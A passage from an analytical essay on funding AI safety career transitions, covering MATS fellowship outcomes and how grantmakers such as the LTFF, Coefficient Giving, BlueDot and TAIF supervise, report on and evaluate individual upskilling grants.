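A structured programme supplies most of that and can also cover living costs. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals, a mentor and $12,000 for computing. It says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Those figures come from a recruiting notice, and many fellows might have done well without MATS because it selects them from a strong field. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis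 of 123 responses to a survey from late 2025, warns that successful and engaged alumni were much more likely to respond.

A smaller and less encouraging set of results covers the four-month extension that 36 MATS scholars did in 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 of them replied to a follow-up from MATS. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no job. As with Sempere's table, the missing replies leave a lot of uncertainty, and the true full-time share for all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. Almost all of those who described their plans at the end of the extension had hoped to join an existing safety organisation, but a third of the later respondents were doing independent research. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had aimed for a leading AI company's safety team and got there.

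These scholars had completed ten weeks of mentored research and then four months more, much more than a typical upskilling grant provides. If some of them were still looking for work, someone coming straight from six months of solo study would probably have had more trouble finding it, at least in 2024.

The two routes overlap, however. Scholars generally needed their own funding for the extension, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, and Bailey used a grant to get into MATS. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might otherwise have been doing, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor. For them, the programme added a mentor and peers, and perhaps sped up their work. In another survey, MATS found that 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

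Self-study can still fill a gap left by programmes, which run on fixed dates, reject most applicants and expect some skill on arrival. A grant can start in any month and suit someone who can't move to Berkeley or London. This is a better case for short grants aimed at a particular next step, with some money for tutors, than for half a year of open-ended reading.

### Are there jobs at the end of it?

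TAIF's case for funding organisations rests on the shortage of jobs. When TAIF launched, EA Funds argued that large new donations were coming and that the field had too few organisations able to hire people and use the money. It thought a first grant of $25,000 often determined whether a pilot project ran at all. That is less than many of the LTFF's six-month study grants, and an organisation that survives can employ several people who have finished their training.

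The MATS results from 2024 support the diagnosis because they show more trained people than places, but they don't show that the next $25,000 does more good in a new organisation. EA Funds expects most of TAIF's grants to return little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest, and it was raising money for the fund when it made the argument. New organisations also need founders and staff who understand the field, some of whom come through training. Jessica Rumbelow, for example, received $195,000 from the LTFF to start an interpretability organisation, largely because of research she had done at MATS.

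The value of a period of study also depends on which skills are in demand when the study ends, and that has been hard to predict. Bailey turned away from testing models for dangerous abilities two weeks before GPT-4 came out, and within a year governments and AI companies were committing to that kind of work. Most of the outcomes described here also date from 2024 or earlier. If AI systems take over more of the engineering in research, months spent rebuilding known algorithms by hand will be less useful as preparation for a job, though they may still help a person judge whether an AI system's work is good. A long, fixed curriculum is the riskiest choice in these conditions, and Bailey and Cai both did well by dropping theirs.

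## Who checks the results, and what grantees risk

A grantee who drops the original plan, as Bailey and Cai both did, has to get the funder to accept the change. Some funders make this harder than others.

LTFF grantees signed an agreement that set out the purpose of the money, the records they had to keep, and when the fund could take the money back. They sent in a progress report every six months. Someone with a six-month grant would normally have written one report, at about the time the money ran out, which was too late for the fund to steer the work. The reports helped managers judge later applications from the same person. In an early public discussion, one manager expected to do most follow-up when people reapplied, because managers were short of time and a funding decision would then depend on the review. But people who found a job after studying, or who gave up, had no reason to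 reapply, so this method was likely to miss the clearest successes and failures.

A fund manager described these terms during an argument about a grant unrelated to self-study. *Review of past grants*, a forum post from June 2024, criticised a $100,000 award for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Little seemed to have come of it. The manager replied that the fund often listed unsatisfactory progress as grounds for reclaiming money, but was nervous about acting on this unless both sides had agreed in advance what satisfactory progress meant. Reclaiming money spent on a different purpose was easier to justify. The fund had also tried paying in stages, but working out the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

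Satisfactory progress is even harder to define for someone learning linear algebra than for someone making a game. A commenter suggested checking whether the grantee had at least put in the hours, and the manager agreed that this mattered. But the LTFF expected full-time work, and Bailey managed about 20 hours of concentrated study a week. Plenty of full-time employees probably manage no more than that, so a fund that checked hours would have to decide which ones to include.

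Coefficient Giving asks CDTF grantees to report any other income or funding they receive during the grant, and asks students to report changes in their enrolment. It may then change the size or length of the award. Its published terms for the programme don't mention regular progress reports. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it described its general practice as an informal phone call with each grantee about every six months, which staff then wrote up internally. It had originally expected to do and publish more follow-up. It is unclear how far this practice extends to individuals on short grants.

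BlueDot Impact supervises its Career Transition grantees much more closely. Every week they send a brief update on what they produced, what they learned, how their thinking changed and their progress against milestones. Over six months that comes to about 26 updates, where the LTFF would have asked for one report. Grantees also have regular check-ins with a staff member, who helps them decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. At the end they write a short report, and BlueDot may contact them again later. Anyone who finds a full-time job during the grant has to tell BlueDot and return the unspent money.

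### Supervision and the freedom to change course

A weekly update might deter some of the opportunists Habryka worried about, including those the 70% rule can't deter, because it makes it more awkward to do nothing. It can also help an honest grantee who is stuck. With regular check-ins, Bailey might have got outside advice sooner on what to study.

People who have to show something every week may choose work that is easy to show, such as copying a small experiment that produces a chart, over a month of probability theory that leaves them little to report. Frequent reporting could also push people to chase results too early, which Möhn at first thought he had done. BlueDot partly guards against this by asking grantees what they have learned and telling them it expects plans to change.

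Close supervision also takes staff time. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the LTFF made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, and its managers mostly worked a few hours a week. They could not have read 263 weekly updates. The manager who defended the fund in 2024 also thought grantees with failed projects were more often overworked than idle. But that impression came from talking to grantees, and few people would tell their funder they had been slacking.

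Even so, most newcomers would probably gain more than they lost from having someone check regularly whether the plan was working.

### What donors can see

The LTFF's early payout reports gave managers' reasons for each grant, which is why so much is known about the Lummis award. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) explains that managers showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it and could refer people who needed privacy to private donors. That December the fund made public reporting optional. Bergal, then its chair, explained in the comments on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (2021) that several people had avoided applying because of the reports. Some worried about their job prospects, and others didn't want it widely known that they were seeking money for mental health support.

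Bergal also stopped requiring managers to write up their reasons, because they were overwhelmed with applications. The fund moved to a database of one-line descriptions. She accepted that donors and other grantmakers would learn less, but thought making more good grants was more important.

Bergal and colleagues count two of 34 grantees who opted out in late 2021. Over the next sixteen months, 52 of 327 (16%) did, and their grants were worth $1.41 million, about 11% of the money. The unreported grants averaged about $27,000, a plausible size for an individual's stipend, compared with $37,000 for all grants. Some of them were probably for self-study, and the rough count of thirty upskilling awards in that period leaves those out.

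Other grantees let the fund publish the purpose and amount of their grants but not their names. Bergal and colleagues list one such grant of $5,300 for someone with PhD-level mathematics to spend three months learning machine learning and replicating an interpretability paper. A donor can judge whether that sounds like a good use of $5,300 but can't find out how it went. For the following eleven months, Zhang and colleagues count 25 anonymised grantees and 13 unreported ones, who together received about a quarter of the money.

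By then, Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymity, which was meant for sensitive personal matters and dangerous information. Zhang suspected that some people asked for it just because being funded publicly can be annoying, but another manager disagreed.

The same report describes how a few highlighted grants turned out. The closest to self-study was $40,680 for Gabriel Mukobi's tuition during a master's degree at Stanford. Mukobi reported that the money replaced part-time work, and that he had published several papers and been accepted to four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. He also said he would finish early and not need the full amount. His case shows that the fund's progress reports could contain exactly the information donors wanted. But managers chose which grants to highlight, so readers can't work out a success rate from these cases.

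### The missing evaluation of upskilling grants

In 2023 a reader of the payout report asked what fraction of upskilling grantees were doing useful work in their field several years later. A fund manager replied that nothing was public yet, but that the fund was evaluating past grants, with a particular focus on upskilling. Light internal checks suggested that these grants were "often pretty useful for accelerating people". The manager hoped to share more solid data within a few months, and wanted outside groups to do most of the evaluation to reduce bias.

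The manager also said there was little long-term evidence because the fund had only been making such grants for a year or two. The reader pointed to the Lummis grant of 2019, and the manager corrected the claim, saying the fund had only recently begun making them in large numbers.

By June 2024 the fund had commissioned some evaluation work and was unhappy with the results. A manager thought a better evaluation should be a priority for the second half of that year. No evaluation of upskilling grants appears to have come out before the LTFF closed in 2026, and the closure announcement doesn't mention one. Donors therefore have to rely on the manager's favourable impression without seeing the numbers behind it.

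A critic who had studied effective altruist grant programmes in 2022 wrote, in the comments on *Review of past grants*, that EA Funds had never published an assessment of its past grants. When another commenter pointed to Sempere's evaluation, the critic said they hadn't known about it, but that about two dozen grants from one fund didn't change the overall picture. Managers mostly agreed that they should do more. One said that better public retrospectives would be near the top of the list if there were more time, but warned donors not to expect anyone funding work on the long-term future to match the rigour of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities.

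That warning is fair for a claim about reducing the risk of catastrophe, but less convincing for the reader's 2023 question, which was mostly about where people now work. One commenter proposed spending 2% of grant money on an outside evaluator, and estimated that $60,000 would buy four to six months of a competent person's time. The LTFF listed about $850,000 in upskilling grants for 2022 and early 2023. Two percent of that is $17,000, which at the commenter's rates would pay for five to seven weeks, enough time to contact about thirty people and follow up with those who don't reply.

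Finding out what the grants changed would be harder. An evaluator could have used the fund's own scores to compare people who just cleared the bar before it rose in late 2022 with similar applicants who missed the higher bar a few months later. The FTX collapse would complicate the comparison because it made other funding harder to find at the same time.

An outside review, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), examined how the LTFF chose its grants. It recommended the fund to donors but found that the fund needed to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster. The reviewers spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, which was enough to check the fund's process but not to survey its grantees.

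### Privacy and public grades

Publicly grading each grantee would be a bad way to fill the gap. Someone who struggles through six months of studying machine learning still has to apply for jobs under the same name, whereas a company whose video game fails can close. Public grades would also discourage the uncertain applicants whom upskilling grants are meant to help. Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private, and a commenter on the video game post praised its author for writing about an organisation rather than a person.

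A fund could avoid most of this problem by publishing totals instead of names, such as how many of its self-study grantees had full-time safety jobs after a year and how many it couldn't reach. Donors suggested something similar when reporting became optional in 2021. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even broad categories.

TAIF has gone further, with EA Funds promising quarterly reports that include totals by cause area and grant size, an assessment of impact, and some representative write-ups. Grants that need privacy will stay out of the public database but count towards the totals. EA Funds expected to publish the first report before the end of 2026. It will answer the question from 2023 only if TAIF counts upskilling grants separately, which it hasn't promised to do.

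Giving What We Can's recommendation of the LTFF doesn't extend to TAIF. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that TAIF has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when TAIF should have a track record to examine.

### What grantees stand to lose

LTFF grantees went without an employer's benefits and security, and the fund's managers took the personal risks seriously. They were comfortable paying for Mukobi's degree partly because universities tend to offer more social support and better mental health safeguards than independent research does.

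Grantees are also responsible for their own tax. Under BlueDot's agreement, the grantee is not its employee, worker or contractor. As a British organisation, BlueDot doesn't issue the usual American tax forms, and it tells grantees to get their own tax advice. They need that advice before they set a budget, because tax could determine how many months the money lasts.

CDTF awards are one-off by default, a member of the programme's staff explained in a public discussion when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. Most awards last less than a year, except those for PhDs, and the funder sometimes warns independent researchers that it is unlikely to renew theirs. The staff member guessed that most grantees found paid positions within a year. A critic in the same discussion advised people not to quit a job for one year of funding, because changing career usually takes longer. The critic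 suggested asking for two or three years of funding, or finding a second funder before quitting. Bailey's move, for example, took about a year and a half.

The funders' rules make it difficult for grantees to protect themselves by earning money elsewhere. BlueDot doesn't allow them to keep even a part-time job, and Coefficient Giving may change an award if the grantee has other income. Each rule makes sense for a funder that wants grantees' full attention or doesn't want to pay costs that someone else covers. But grantees who have no savings are left depending on a single source of income that they know will stop.

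Money can also fail to arrive on time. In July 2023 the LTFF put on hold grants it had already judged worth funding. Bergal called the hold temporary and expected to make several of the grants after a round of fundraising. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. But the fund's bar rose again that summer, and people on hold could not know whether their grants would be among those made. In one respect this is worse than a rejection, because a rejected applicant can accept another offer without guilt.

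Funders have taken some steps to reduce these risks. Bergal apologised for the LTFF's unreliable response times and changed the application form to warn applicants that the fund might miss their deadlines and that they should also apply elsewhere. When the fund closed, it kept considering open applications, and applicants it had passed to Lightcone Commons didn't have to start again. Along with money, BlueDot offers introductions and advice, which may shorten the job search. Open Philanthropy's help for people affected by FTX's collapse was the largest rescue, but it came after the damage and not everyone qualified.

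The LTFF also sometimes paid for the gap after study or research. In March 2023 it gave an anonymous grantee $12,000 to cover two months of living expenses before they started at an American think tank. A funder that has paid for six months of training could lose the benefit if the person has to take unrelated work while waiting for a job to start, so a small reserve for such gaps may be better value than another month of study.
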